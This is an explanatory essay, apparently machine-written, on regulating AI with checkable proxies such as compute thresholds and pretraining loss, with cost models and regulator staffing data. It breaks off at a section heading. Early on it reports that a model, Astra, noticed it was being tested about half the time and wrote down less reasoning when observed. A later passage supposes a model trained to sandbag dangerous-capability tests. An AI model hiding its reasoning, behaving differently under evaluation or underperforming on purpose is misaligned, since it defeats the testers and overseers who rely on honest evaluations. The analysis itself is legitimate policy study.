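# Regulating AI with checkable proxies when regulators lack technical capacity

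## What it means to regulate by a proxy

Regulating by a proxy means attaching a legal duty to something an official can measure instead of the thing the official cares about. In AI policy, the usual reason is that officials lack technical expertise. An official may have to decide whether a new AI model needs restrictions without being able to evaluate it. The official can accept the developer's account of the risk, or apply a rule based on a quantity an outsider can verify, such as the amount of computation used to train the model. The official can also delay the decision, but the developer can release the model in the meantime.

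Better-equipped examiners face the same difficulty. Rodriguez (2026), in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own*, describes safety tests on OpenAI's model Astra in which researchers found that the model could tell it was being tested about half the time. Astra also wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading it. The testers told OpenAI that they could not say whether Astra was safe, and the company released it. OpenAI acknowledges in *How we measure alignment* that nobody can place a model in every situation it might meet, so its own researchers also rely on proxies, namely evaluations and observations in constrained settings. Those take experts to run and interpret, so a regulator without experts needs simpler proxies.

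### The speed limit as a model

A road authority's target is safe driving, and its patrol officers measure speed as a proxy. In AI regulation, the target is a low risk of serious harm from an AI system, and the proxy is whatever measurable quantity a rule uses in its place.

The legal philosopher Frederick Schauer contrasted a "Speed Limit 55" sign with an instruction to drive safely. A driver can be safe above 55 miles per hour or dangerous below it. *The Governance Misspecification Problem*, a law article that retells the example, explains that the speed limit is still much easier for drivers to follow and for officers to enforce consistently. Lawyers call the speed limit a rule because it sets the test in advance, and the instruction a standard because what counts as safe is judged case by case.

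Administrability is how cheaply, quickly and consistently officials can apply and enforce a rule. Fidelity is how closely the cases a rule catches match the cases it should catch, given its target. A speed limit has high administrability because an officer can check speed with a radar gun, without judging the driver's skill, the brakes or the weather. It loses some fidelity in exchange, and economists have a theory of when such a loss is worth accepting.

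Someone other than the regulated company has to be able to check the proxy. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which the state's governor requested, concludes from an earlier AI policy in New York that a rule may have little effect if each company decides alone whether the rule covers it. The report also describes how a proxy becomes law through a threshold, a value at which a legal duty begins or ends. Most risks rise gradually, so a model just under the threshold is hardly safer than one just over it.

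### Over-inclusion and under-inclusion

A threshold can go wrong by catching harmless cases, which is over-inclusion, or by missing dangerous ones, which is under-inclusion.

| | The rule catches the model | The rule misses the model |
|---|---|---|
| **Dangerous model** | Correct | Under-inclusion: the danger goes unaddressed |
| **Harmless model** | Over-inclusion: the developer bears a burden for nothing | Correct |

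*The Governance Misspecification Problem* collects examples of legislatures making both mistakes with new technology. In 2011 Nevada passed the first US statute on driverless cars, but it defined "autonomous vehicle" so loosely that the term covered ordinary new cars with automatic collision avoidance. The legislature had to repeal the law and write another. Congress made the opposite mistake in the Audio Home Recording Act of 1992, which required royalties on digital recording equipment but left out recordings stored on computer hard drives. When the record industry sued the maker of an early MP3 player, the court held that the Act didn't cover the device, and the law was soon obsolete.

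What counts as a mistake depends on the target. The same article discusses the philosopher H.L.A. Hart's hypothetical rule, "no vehicles in the park". If the purpose is to spare visitors diesel fumes, the rule needlessly bans vehicles that emit none. If the purpose is quiet, it fails to ban loudspeakers carried in by hand. Likewise, a regulator who has not decided which harms an AI rule should prevent cannot judge how good the rule is.

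In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) observe that nobody knows with much confidence how much risk comes with a given amount of training compute, so a low threshold may catch many harmless models and a high one may miss dangerous ones. Moving the threshold reduces one error but increases the other. To reduce both, a regulator needs a proxy that tracks risk more closely, or a further review of the models the rule has caught.

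### Triggers and pass marks

A threshold can be a trigger, which starts closer scrutiny, or a pass mark, which ends scrutiny because meeting it counts as being safe enough. US banking law uses a trigger when it places banks with $250 billion or more in assets under heightened supervision by the Federal Reserve. Crossing that threshold does not imply that a bank is unsound. The US limit on lead in children's products, 100 parts per million in any part a child can reach, works roughly as a pass mark, since a toy that tests below it can go on sale as far as lead is concerned. Bommasani and colleagues list both laws as examples of thresholds, though they do not separate them in these terms.

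The same error rate does different harm in each. In a hypothetical group of 100 new models, 10 are dangerous, and a proxy misjudges 10% of both the dangerous and the harmless models. The rule catches 9 dangerous models and 9 harmless ones, misses 1 dangerous model, and correctly leaves 81 alone.

If the threshold is a trigger, 18 models go to a closer examination. A competent examiner clears the 9 harmless ones, whose developers lose some time and the cost of testing. The dangerous model that fell below the threshold goes unexamined, which is serious, but the regulator can lower the threshold and pay for more examinations. If the threshold is a pass mark, no later step corrects its errors. Nine harmless models stay restricted, and one dangerous model reaches the public with official clearance. A stricter mark would have stopped that model but would also shut out more harmless ones.

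Defenders of training-compute thresholds have mostly wanted them as triggers. Heim and Koessler read the thresholds in the EU's AI Act and in a since-rescinded US executive order the same way. They would use the threshold as an initial filter that requires a developer to notify the government and evaluate the model, and the safeguards required would then depend on the results. They accept precautionary safeguards at the threshold itself, provided that the developer can drop them later if they prove unnecessary. In late 2024, Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* described how such a trigger could be adjusted in light of evidence. Every model above a given size would be tested for dangerous capabilities, and the threshold would be raised if the tests found none.

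A regulator with little technical capacity, meaning the staff, skills, tools and access it needs to assess AI systems itself, can use a trigger to decide which systems need closer scrutiny, but someone still has to carry out that scrutiny. If neither the agency nor an outside auditor can do it, the developer's report goes to an official who cannot judge it, and the trigger becomes a filing requirement. A trigger can also become a pass mark without any change in the law, if companies and the public start to assume that the state has found any model below the threshold safe.

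### Four proxies for the risk of an AI model

Four kinds of quantity recur in AI laws and proposals. They differ in who can check them and how early in a model's life they become known. Timing limits what a rule can require. As Bommasani and colleagues point out, a regulator can hardly demand care with training data from a developer who learns only after release that the rule applies.

Measures of developer size or spending include head count, revenue and the money spent building a model. Financial auditors can check these figures from a company's books. A company knows its size before it trains a model, but the model's final cost is known only when the work ends. Bommasani and colleagues advise against generic size thresholds because they can miss small firms that build influential and possibly risky models, as the Chinese developer DeepSeek did, while covering very large companies in other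 industries that are only trying out AI.

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that computers perform to train a model. In Heim and Koessler's example, an Nvidia A100 chip running at 312 trillion operations per second completes about 1.9 × 10²⁰ operations in a week, and multiplying that by the number of chips gives the total. A developer can estimate the total before training starts, and the company that supplies the computing power can verify usage without learning the developer's proprietary details. Heim and Koessler would count only pretraining, the large first stage in which a model learns from a mass of data, toward the total, whereas a recital of the EU's AI Act also includes the later stages that improve the model.

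Pretraining loss is a model's average error in predicting held-out text, meaning text that the developer kept out of the training data, before those later stages begin. For each token (a word or piece of a word) in that text, the tester takes the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. The loss is the average of these probabilities' negative logarithms:

L = −(1/N) Σ log p(tokenᵢ | earlier tokens)

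A perfect predictor would score 0. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* proposes common limits on AI development based partly on this measure. It gives scores of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, about 0.91 for GPT-4 and below 0.8 for the company's latest models. The score is available once pretraining ends and does not depend on the next stage, reinforcement learning. Kaplan (2026) explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that this stage teaches a model skills such as solving science problems and writing code.

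Outsiders have trouble checking OpenAI's published scores because OpenAI computes them on its own internal code, and developers use different test data and cut text into tokens differently. Microsoft made a direct comparison, reporting a score of 0.819 for its model MAI-2 Base. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes Microsoft's explanation that it had OpenAI's permission to use the test set and that its model cuts text into tokens in the same way. A regulator would need similar access to every developer it supervised, or a test set that all of them accepted.

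A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, such as finding software flaws, with a scoring rule. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many benchmark results into one capability score, and Anthropic keeps an internal version, the AECI. Anyone with access to the model and the tasks can rerun a benchmark, but only once the model has been trained. A company may also use a model internally for some time before outsiders get access. In *How to pace the US frontier*, the AI Futures Project therefore suggests that third parties evaluate internal models, using some private benchmarks that companies cannot easily game.

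### What the evidence has to answer

Researchers mostly compare proxies with capability, itself a stand-in for risk, because serious harms from AI are too few and too hard to forecast for a direct comparison with risk. Heim and Koessler call training compute a crude proxy for capability and an even cruder one for the risk of large-scale harm. Pretraining loss is also an imperfect proxy. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which have roughly equal losses but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning, and a limit on loss alone would have treated the two models as equals.

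Once a government enforces a proxy, companies may game it by changing its measured value without the corresponding change in risk. After the United States restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022, Nvidia modified its A100 and H100 chips to comply and sold the new versions there, although they were still useful for training advanced models. A year later, the Commerce Department extended the controls to those versions. A limit on pretraining loss might lead to a similar response. According to Lorica, Anthropic warns that laboratories would have an incentive to get more out of reinforcement learning instead.

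Technical progress can also make a proxy ineffective when nobody is trying to evade it. *The Governance Misspecification Problem* gives the example of US export controls, which in 1991 defined a supercomputer as a machine capable of more than 195 million theoretical operations per second. As foreign manufacturers caught up, the government raised the figure to 1,500 million in 1994, 7,000 million in 1996 and, by the end of 2000, 85,000 million. By then buyers could link cheap computers into clusters that outperformed most supercomputers, so the limit no longer kept computing power from anyone, yet controls of this type stayed in force until 2006. The paper predicts that thresholds on training compute will become less reliable in two ways. More developers with modest budgets will exceed them as computing gets cheaper, and more capable models will stay under them as algorithms improve.

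The AI Futures Project regards its own measurable limits on AI development as imperfect proxies for lower risk. In principle, it would prefer to cap the risk each company creates, as estimated by independent assessors. But it warns that these assessments are subjective and so less robust to an incompetent or malicious government. An official with discretion over risk estimates could use them to punish a company the government dislikes, whereas a slowdown based on compute applies to all the leading companies equally. A compute threshold therefore has to be compared with what a particular agency would actually do with its existing staff, which in some cases is no assessment at all.

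## What legal and economic theory predicts

Legal economists see a trade-off in how precisely a law is worded. A precise law leads to mistakes because its authors cannot foresee every case, while a vague law is slow and expensive to apply. Much of the theory is based on agencies that license pilots, charter banks or pay disability benefits. Applied to AI, it supports case-by-case judgement because there are few advanced models, but it also supports rules because there is a shortage of people able to judge those models.

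### Precision and its costs

In *The Optimal Precision of Administrative Rules* (1983), the law professor Colin Diver imagines an official deciding when airline pilots must retire. Ideally, a pilot would stop flying once the expected cost of the accidents he might cause exceeded the cost of replacing him. The official could ground every pilot at 60, or ground anyone who poses "an unreasonable risk of an accident". A longer rule could list the combinations of age, flying hours, blood pressure, eyesight and other measurements that would ground a pilot.

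Diver compares these versions on three qualities. A law is transparent if its words mean the same thing to everyone who uses it, accessible if people can apply it easily, and congruent if it produces the outcomes its author wanted. Congruence is close to fidelity, and the other two qualities make up most of administrability. The age limit is transparent and accessible but grounds healthy pilots. The tables may sort pilots accurately, but they take a lot of work to use. "Unreasonable risk" seems congruent, but examiners may disagree about what it means.

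That disagreement makes a vague law less accurate than it looks. In Diver's terms, making a law more precise can replace errors of misapplication, where an official misreads a sensible standard, with errors of misspecification, where the rule itself fits its purpose poorly.

Allowing exceptions to an age limit for pilots helps less than one might expect. A law that lets "reasonably healthy" pilots over 60 keep flying is vague again, and one that requires them to lift a certain weight and run a certain distance adds another crude proxy. Applications for exemption also use up much of the time that the age limit saved.

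The wording of a law affects how many people comply, how many cases are decided wrongly, and how much work the law takes to draft and apply. Diver expects the most important of these effects to vary by setting. Clear wording is especially valuable where people can easily hide violations, as in overfishing. Very serious mistakes, such as wrongful executions, justify more flexible or more intricate laws. Agencies with heavy caseloads tend to prefer bright-line rules, and large committees tend to choose vague language because it leaves their members less to agree on.

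A crude proxy can be worth keeping when no better predictor exists, which is also a common defence of using training compute. The US Federal Aviation Administration adopted an age-60 limit for pilots in 1959, although it conceded that its data did not show a particular age at which flying became hazardous. A National Institutes of Health panel later found no convincing medical evidence for 60 or any other age, but recommended keeping the limit because no available test predicted a pilot's decline well enough to replace it. By the early 1980s, 500 to 1,000 pilots reached 60 each year, and training a new one cost an estimated $250,000. Diver thought the balance hard to strike but supported the limit, partly because it avoided many individual hearings.

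Disability insurance had a far larger caseload, with fifty state agencies and about 700 judges deciding more than a million claims a year. In 1978 the Social Security Administration introduced a grid that converts a claimant's physical capacity, age, education and work experience into a decision. The grid makes mistakes, but Diver considers them tolerable because they cluster among borderline claimants, for whom a wrong decision does society relatively little harm. A compute threshold's mistakes would be tolerable for the same reason if risk rose smoothly with compute. But a small model built to design pathogens could fall far below the threshold and still be very dangerous.

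For bank charters, Diver defends the opposite approach, a vague standard. In the 1970s, the Comptroller of the Currency received only about 120 formal applications a year to open a national bank. The office decided them centrally, using a loose list of factors such as the quality of management and the needs of the community. Diver argues that a bank's prospects depend on too many local conditions for a simple rule, and that with so few cases, writing a better rule would not be worth the effort. More generally, he expects licensing standards to be vaguer than prohibitions because regulators have to predict how an applicant will turn out.

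Approving an advanced AI model resembles chartering a bank more than paying a disability claim, because there are few applicants, a single agency can decide, and each decision involves a prediction about something complicated. Under this part of the theory, such decisions should be left to the agency's judgement, provided that its judgement is sound. There was reason to doubt the judgement of the Comptroller of the Currency, since a Senate committee found in 1980 that the office's reviewers often disagreed with one another and that several of its economic forecasts had been far off.

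### Paying once or paying in every case

Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, observes that rules usually cost more to create, while standards cost more to interpret and apply. Because the cost of creating a rule arises once and the cost of interpreting a standard recurs with every case, rules become more economical relative to standards as the number of cases grows.

If F is the cost of drafting a law, v the cost of applying it to one case and n the number of cases, then

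total cost = F + v × n

Suppose a rule costs 500 to draft and 1 to apply to each case, while a standard costs 50 to draft and 10 to apply. Their total costs are equal at 50 cases. The standard is cheaper with fewer cases (250 against 520 at 20 cases), and the rule is cheaper with more (700 against 2,050 at 200 cases).

An AI law is applied more often than the regulator examines models, because every developer that might fall under the law has to work out whether it does. A company can compare its planned training run with a compute threshold in an afternoon. If the law instead requires "reasonable care", the company may need lawyers and outside specialists, which small developers can least afford, and could still learn only in court that it guessed wrong.

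Whether the law's details are set before or after people act also affects their behaviour. Kaplow argues that people are more likely to follow the law when they can easily find out what it requires. Even a standard that a court would interpret perfectly does little good if nobody can predict the interpretation.

Kaplow also separates the choice between rules and standards from the choice between simple and complex laws. A single speed limit is wrong in some cases because it is simple, and only indirectly because the legislature fixed it in advance. The legislature could have set different limits for rain, darkness and heavy lorries. A lawmaker unhappy with a compute threshold could add the type of training data or the model's intended use, and still have a rule. A more detailed rule takes more work to draft, and the detail helps only if the drafters already know what matters. With AI, they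 can learn much of this only after a model has been built.

### Rules as a substitute for expertise

Bank examiners and judges in rich countries have long training, so the choice between rules and standards can depend on caseload and the consequences of mistakes. In 2006 the economist Hans-Bernd Schäfer argued that where trained officials are scarce, precise legal norms can partly take their place. *Taking Laws in Developing Countries* (Schäfer 2018) restates the argument and applies it to the expropriation of land. An official who applies a broad standard has to gather facts, weigh them and relate them to the purpose of the law. Poorly trained officials do this slowly and make more mistakes. A country with few experts should therefore have them draft precise laws that everyone else can apply.

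In one example, a company president sells a company asset to another firm that he owns. US law allows the sale if the price is fair, so a judge may have to estimate what an unrelated buyer would have paid. A country with inexperienced judges could instead ban such sales. The ban would block some legitimate sales, but a judge could enforce it while knowing almost nothing about business. Schäfer adds that a corrupt judge would find the ban harder to get around, because journalists and auditors can see when a judge ignores it. Under the fair-price rule, a bribed judge can pass off a dishonest valuation as a difference of opinion.

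The American judge Richard Posner similarly suggested that modernising countries might adopt relatively precise rules before investing heavily in better judges. Economic growth would then help pay for more ambitious reforms. On this view, precise rules are a step in building an institution, and a country can relax them as its officials improve.

The argument for rules assumes that someone has enough expertise to write a good one, even if few people could apply a standard well. Countries can borrow that expertise, as Russia did when two American law professors drafted its corporate code, using precise provisions they hoped would be largely self-enforcing. The professors could draw on long experience of how company insiders cheat outside investors, but no government has comparable experience with advanced AI.

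Schäfer's case for precise rules also depends on stability. Where technical or social change quickly alters what the best rule would be, he considers standards more likely to be efficient, since officials can reinterpret them without new legislation. AI changes quickly, which favours standards, but reinterpreting a standard takes the expertise that the regulator lacks. A precise threshold still requires experts, but only a small group to revise the number periodically, as US officials had to do with the definition of a supercomputer in the 1990s.

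### Violations that are easy to see

Even skilled officials may enforce a law poorly if violations are hard to find. Economists generally prefer taxes on harmful activities to outright limits, because a firm that gains more than the harm it causes can pay the tax and continue. Glaeser and Shleifer (2001), in *A Reason for Quantity Regulation*, point out that this preference leaves out the cost of enforcement. Their example is the sale of alcohol on Sundays. A tax on Sunday sales would let the keenest customers pay extra, but a shop could record Sunday's sales as Saturday's, and an inspector would have to go through its books to find out. If Sunday sales are illegal, the inspector can drive past and see whether the shop is open. Neighbours and rival shops can report it too.

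In their model, an enforcer gains A from proving a violation in court, and proving it costs c. Discovering unpaid tax costs a further K, while discovering a breach of the ban costs nothing. The enforcer acts only when the gain exceeds the total cost.

| Enforcer's gain | What works |
|---|---|
| More than K + c | The tax, which keeps only the firms whose benefits exceed the harm they do |
| Between c and K + c | The ban, which shuts down every firm |
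| Less than c | Neither |

If a conviction is worth 10 to the enforcer, proof costs 4 and discovering unpaid tax costs 8, nobody will enforce the tax, because that would cost 12. The ban costs only 4 to enforce, so it will be enforced. It closes firms that should have stayed open, but in the model that is better than letting every firm operate unchecked.

This last result assumes that the unregulated industry does more harm than good overall. If its benefits were larger, leaving it unregulated would be better than the ban. The model also compares limits with taxes and does not include an expert who examines each firm. Still, the cost K closely resembles the cost of discovering that an AI model is dangerous. Discovering that a training run exceeded a compute threshold may be cheaper, because a cloud provider or an employee could report it. This advantage shrinks if a developer trains in its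 own data centre and its employees stay silent.

### A worked example

An invented example shows how these arguments combine. Developers release 100 models a year, of which 10 are dangerous. Each dangerous model that escapes restriction does society 100 units of harm, and each restriction on a harmless model does 5. A regulator can use a simple rule or assess the models itself, skillfully or unskillfully.

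| Method | Dangerous models missed | Harmless models restricted | Running cost | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple rule | 3 (cost 300) | 15 (cost 75) | 20 | 395 |
| Skilled judgement | 1 (cost 100) | 5 (cost 25) | 150 | 275 |
| Unskilled judgement | 5 (cost 500) | 20 (cost 100) | 150 | 750 |

Whether a regulator should assess models itself or use the rule depends on its technical capacity. A skilled regulator should assess them itself, because this costs 130 more than running the rule but avoids mistakes worth 250. For an unskilled regulator, assessments cost just as much and lead to more mistakes than the rule would, so switching to the rule saves 355.

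An agency halfway between unskilled and skilled would still do better with the rule. If errors fall steadily as skill improves, the agency has to get about three quarters of the way to skilled before its own judgement works better. A new AI office with a handful of good engineers might therefore be right to rely on a threshold for some years.

The rule would also be cheaper than even skilled judgement if a missed dangerous model cost less than 40 instead of 100, because the expert's greater accuracy would no longer justify the added expense. A government could therefore reasonably prefer simple rules for low-risk uses of AI, however good its staff were.

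Another option is a blanket restriction on all 100 models, like the ban that closes every shop on Sunday. It would miss no harmful models but needlessly restrict 90 harmless ones, at a cost of 450 plus enforcement, well below the 750 for unskilled judgement. But the 450 assumes that the ninetieth needless restriction costs no more than the first. In reality, users who lose one harmless model can switch to another unless the state has restricted them all.

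The rule also reduces the benefit of building capacity. An agency that relies on unskilled judgement would gain 475 a year by becoming skilled, while one that already uses the rule would gain only 120. A finance ministry might then refuse to pay for specialists because the threshold seems to be working. Its calculation would hold only while the rule misses no more than three dangerous models, and companies have reasons to act in ways that increase that number.

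### When companies respond

In *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (1991), Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom studied what happens when an employer can measure only part of a worker's job. Their examples include teachers whose pay depends on test scores. The bonus encourages teachers to work on whatever the test covers and discourages them from spending time on curiosity or clear writing, since that time could have gone toward earning the bonus. If the unmeasured work matters enough, the employer may do best to offer a small bonus or a fixed salary.

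A safety team at an AI company must similarly choose how to divide its time. Suppose ten engineers would normally split their time equally between known cyber risks and a search for dangers nobody has listed yet. A law then requires every model to pass a particular cyber test before release, so the company moves three engineers from the open-ended search to the test. Its score improves, but its models may become more dangerous overall because less effort goes into finding unlisted dangers.

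The result depends on the two kinds of work competing for the same hours, and on the company doing some unmeasured safety work without a legal reward. If preparing for the test also helped engineers find unknown dangers, a strong incentive would do less harm. Holmström and Milgrom also suggest separating jobs, so that some people do the measurable work and others do the rest. A regulator could imitate this by requiring a company to keep a team for open-ended safety research, though the quality of that team's work would be hard to check. The regulator could also attach weaker consequences to the score, because a company has less reason to distort a number that leads to a notification than one that decides whether it may sell its product.

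George Baker (2002), in *Distortion and Risk in Optimal Incentive Contracts*, gives a way to judge the quality of a measure. Each action a company can take has some effect on the measure and some effect on the target. A measure works well if the actions that improve it also improve the target in the same proportions. Baker represents each set of effects as an arrow, and a wider angle between the two arrows means a more distorted measure.

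Suppose a company can lower its measured compute either by training a weaker model or by moving work into a stage of training that the rule does not count. One unit of effort spent weakening the model lowers both measured compute and risk by 1. One unit spent moving work lowers measured compute by 1 and leaves risk unchanged. With weakening the model listed first, the reductions are (1, 0) for risk and (1, 1) for measured compute, and these two vectors are 45 degrees apart.

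If the cost of each kind of effort rises with its square and the measure has no random error, even the best-chosen incentive yields only a fraction of the net benefit of rewarding lower risk directly. The fraction is the square of the cosine of the angle:

cos² 45° = 1/2

If moving the work lowers the measure by 3 for each unit of effort, the fraction falls to a tenth. The company puts most of its effort into the easier way of improving its number.

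Baker's analysis explains why a high correlation between a proxy and risk does not settle whether the proxy is suitable for a law. Compute and risk could rise together almost perfectly in historical data, and compute could still be a poor measure, because companies had no reason before the law to move work between stages to change the measured amount. The regulator also needs to know how else a company could change that amount, and how cheaply.

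### Four versions of Goodhart's law

The general problem is known as Goodhart's law, after the British economist Charles Goodhart. Writing about monetary policy in 1975, he argued that a statistical regularity tends to break down when policymakers use it for control. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways this can happen, only one of which requires anyone to outwit the regulator.

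The regressional variant of Goodhart's law comes from chance. Any score mixes what the regulator wants to know with luck, so choosing the highest scores also selects for luck. If half of the variation in a safety test's results is random, a model that scores 20 points above average should be expected to be only about 10 points safer than average. A developer who tests ten versions and releases the one with the best result will tend to overestimate its safety, even with honest testing. The regulator can correct for this by requiring a margin above the pass mark.

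In the extremal variant of Goodhart's law, a relationship that holds for ordinary values fails at unusual ones. A regulator might study dozens of models and find that capability rises predictably as pretraining loss falls, but the pattern might not hold for a new model with a lower loss than any of them. This is a particular worry for rules about the most advanced systems, which by definition lie at the edge of the data.

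The causal variant arises when the regulator changes the proxy without changing what produces the target. Suppose careful management tends to lead companies both to employ large safety teams and to build safer models. A law requiring at least 50 safety staff would not make a careless company careful, because the company could hire 50 people and ignore their advice.

The last variant, which Manheim and Garrabrant call adversarial, is the closest to gaming. It involves someone with different aims who knows how the proxy works. For example, a developer could train a model to fail a test of dangerous skills even though users could restore those skills with a little further training. Similarly, Glaeser and Shleifer note that when Mexico limited its banks' foreign borrowing, the banks used elaborate swap contracts to borrow abroad anyway. An adversary can also exploit the other weaknesses on purpose,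 for instance by repeating a noisy test until the model passes.

Different kinds of proxy failure call for different remedies. Fines for manipulation may deter a developer from hiding a model's capabilities, but they don't correct for luck or for a pattern that no longer holds under new conditions. Secret test questions make it harder to prepare for a test, but they don't correct a mistaken assumption about what causes what. A regulator with little technical capacity may see that its proxy is failing without knowing why, and so choose the wrong remedy.

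In the worked example, each additional dangerous model that the rule misses adds 100 to the rule's cost. The total is 495 with four misses and 695 with six. With seven, it is 795, which exceeds the 750 cost of unskilled judgement. Companies needed to get only four more dangerous models past the rule to remove its large initial advantage.

This calculation favours the unskilled regulator by holding its errors constant, although companies can also mislead an official who doesn't understand their evidence. If their presentations raised the official's misses from five to seven, unskilled judgement would cost 950, and the rule would still cost less until it missed nine. The better choice therefore depends on whether companies find it easier to get around the threshold or to persuade an official.

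Updating the rule may be cheaper than abandoning it. If experts could restore it to three misses for an additional 50 a year, its total cost would be 445, less than the total cost of leaving the rule alone and tolerating even one more miss. The regulator could hire those experts for a short period each year, but it would need to notice that the rule had deteriorated. Companies that have avoided the rule will not appear in the agency's files, so the regulator would have to examine at least some of the models below the threshold.

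### What these models leave out

The example assumes that every missed model causes a loss of 100, which would be reasonable for ordinary accidents. If one missed model in a hundred also caused a disaster costing 50,000, the average cost of a miss would rise from 100 to 600. The original rule would then cost 1,895 a year and skilled judgement 775, while restricting all 100 models would still cost 450 plus enforcement. A small change in the assumed chance of disaster can therefore matter more than the difference between a good threshold and a mediocre one, and nobody can estimate that chance precisely.

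Irreversible harm also makes it riskier to rely on regulators learning from their mistakes. Diver expects badly drafted rules to improve over time, as the people they hurt complain and officials adjust. A government can lift a needless restriction after a year, and the developer will have lost a year's sales. But if a developer publishes the weights of a dangerous model (the numbers that make it work), nobody can recall the copies. This asymmetry is a reason to accept more over-inclusion at first, when the regulator knows least. It is less helpful for deciding how long to wait, since delaying a harmless medical model by a year can also lead to deaths.

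Rapid technical change can make a rule more expensive than a standard. In the earlier figures, a rule had to handle 50 cases to recover its higher drafting cost, which takes two and a half years at 20 models a year. If new training methods make the threshold useless after 18 months, the rule will have handled only 30 cases, and the standard would have been cheaper. Officials who know this may spend less on drafting, and a hastily written threshold is likely to produce more errors from the start.

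The simplest versions of these models also assume that the regulator wants what is best for the public. *Regulation, competition, and the social control of business*, an article in *Public Choice*, contrasts two views of why regulation exists. George Stigler argued in 1971 that its main purpose is to promote private interests. Andrei Shleifer and his co-authors have since defended the growth of regulatory institutions as an efficient way to control business. If Stigler is right about a particular agency, more experts may not improve its decisions for the public, because the experts may serve the industry.

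Precise rules limit favouritism in individual cases but do not prevent companies from influencing how the rules are written. A developer could lobby for a threshold just above the size of its own next model, or for one that applies mainly to its competitors. Vague laws can protect established companies too. Diver suggests that American television stations benefited from the obscure standards for renewing their licences, because challenging an existing station was expensive and uncertain. Only 17 contested television hearings took place between 1961 and 1978. The public is rarely as well organised as the industry, so it has less influence over either kind of law.

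Officials can also misuse discretion without industry influence. US immigration officers had wide freedom to decide whether visitors could become permanent residents, and a study that Diver cites found that the agency reversed more than 90% of the refusals that applicants appealed. Those applicants probably had stronger cases than the rest, but the reversal rate still suggests that many people's futures depended on which officer read the file. An AI developer in the same position might decide that pleasing the official would help it more than improving the model.

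Even an honest agency may choose badly if, like the one Diver describes, it minimises its own cost of writing and enforcing rules and ignores what its mistakes cost everyone else. In the worked example, it would choose the rule at 20 over skilled judgement at 150, leaving the public 120 a year worse off.

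## What staffing records show about regulators' technical capacity

The case for a simple rule depends on the agency being a poor judge of AI models. Staffing records give a rough idea of how poor, and they show that governments lack different things. The European Union has strong legal powers but few specialists. The United States has capable specialists, but little money for them and no law that makes companies cooperate. The United Kingdom has the largest technical team but cannot order a company to do anything.

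### Staff, money and powers

The European Commission's AI Office enforces the EU's AI Act. Shortly before its main powers took effect on 2 August 2026, the Commission told a member of the European Parliament that the office had more than 140 staff, including over 40 in its AI safety unit. *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* (Pisonero Hernández) reports that most of those 40 had technical backgrounds. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) gives a slightly lower count of 36 people in the unit in late July. *EU blir världens AI-polis*, a Swedish article published by Dagens PS in August, cites a researcher's estimate that about 35 people supervised the most powerful models and that the work would need more than 150.

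The AI Office is growing. On 31 July, AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026) reported an expansion of 38 people to monitor AI companies. The European Commission expects about 40 enforcement posts during 2027, according to its call for applicants from the same month, *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026). The two figures may overlap. The 40 posts include lawyers, operations staff and paralegals as well as technologists. They depend on a budget the EU had not yet agreed. Contracts initially last one year and can be extended to a total of six.

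Pay is part of the reason the EU AI Office has struggled to hire technical staff. In autumn 2025, Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reported that the office advertised lightly taxed salaries of $55,000 to $120,000, while technical staff at leading AI companies could easily earn seven figures. Recruits also had to be EU citizens, and some candidates took other jobs during the several months that hiring took. Applications for lead scientific adviser closed in December 2024, and the post was still empty the following autumn.

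The office's powers, by contrast, are extensive. Its director, Lucilla Sioli, listed them in Agence Europe's *MEPs warn that EU rules are inadequate to deal with AI models*. It can request information, obtain access to models for evaluation and fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover. In extreme cases, it can restrict a model's availability in the EU.

In the United States, the main testing body is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). By October 2026 the government had renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. Congress gave it $10 million for fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the two previous years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. IFP, a Washington think tank, puts the figure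 at about $15 million because it also counts half of a two-year federal loan. For fiscal 2027 the administration asked to increase the center's funding from $11 million to $28 million, according to *NIST Budget Update*, which Gates and Szakal (2026) presented to NIST's advisers in June.

The UK's AI Security Institute had about 250 staff in August 2025, about 90 of them technical. It can pay above ordinary civil service rates and hire people of nearly any nationality for many technical jobs. In November 2026, AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* reported that the American centre's $10 million was about one-eighth of the British institute's annual budget, which implies a British budget of roughly $80 million.

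NIST's budget slides give no headcount for CAISI, but in July 2026, Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reported that the British institute had more than three times as many staff as CAISI. If the British institute still had about 250, CAISI had fewer than about 85.

| Body | Staff | Money | Access to models |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | Over 140, with over 40 in the safety unit (mid-2026) | €46.5 million (autumn 2025) | Legal right since August 2026 |
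| US CAISI/CAISSI | Probably under 85 (July 2026) | $10 million a year, plus a loan (fiscal 2026) | Voluntary agreements |
| UK AI Security Institute | About 250, of whom 90 technical (August 2025) | About $80 million a year (November 2026) | Developers' consent |

American states have passed their own AI laws. *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) describes how California and New York require the largest developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents to state officials, and how Illinois will soon make developers hire independent auditors. However many people the state offices employ, an official can check that a framework exists without being able to judge its quality. California will have a harder task, because it will soon designate and oversee organisations that verify AI risks, and it will have to decide which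 of them are competent.

### Four shortages with different remedies

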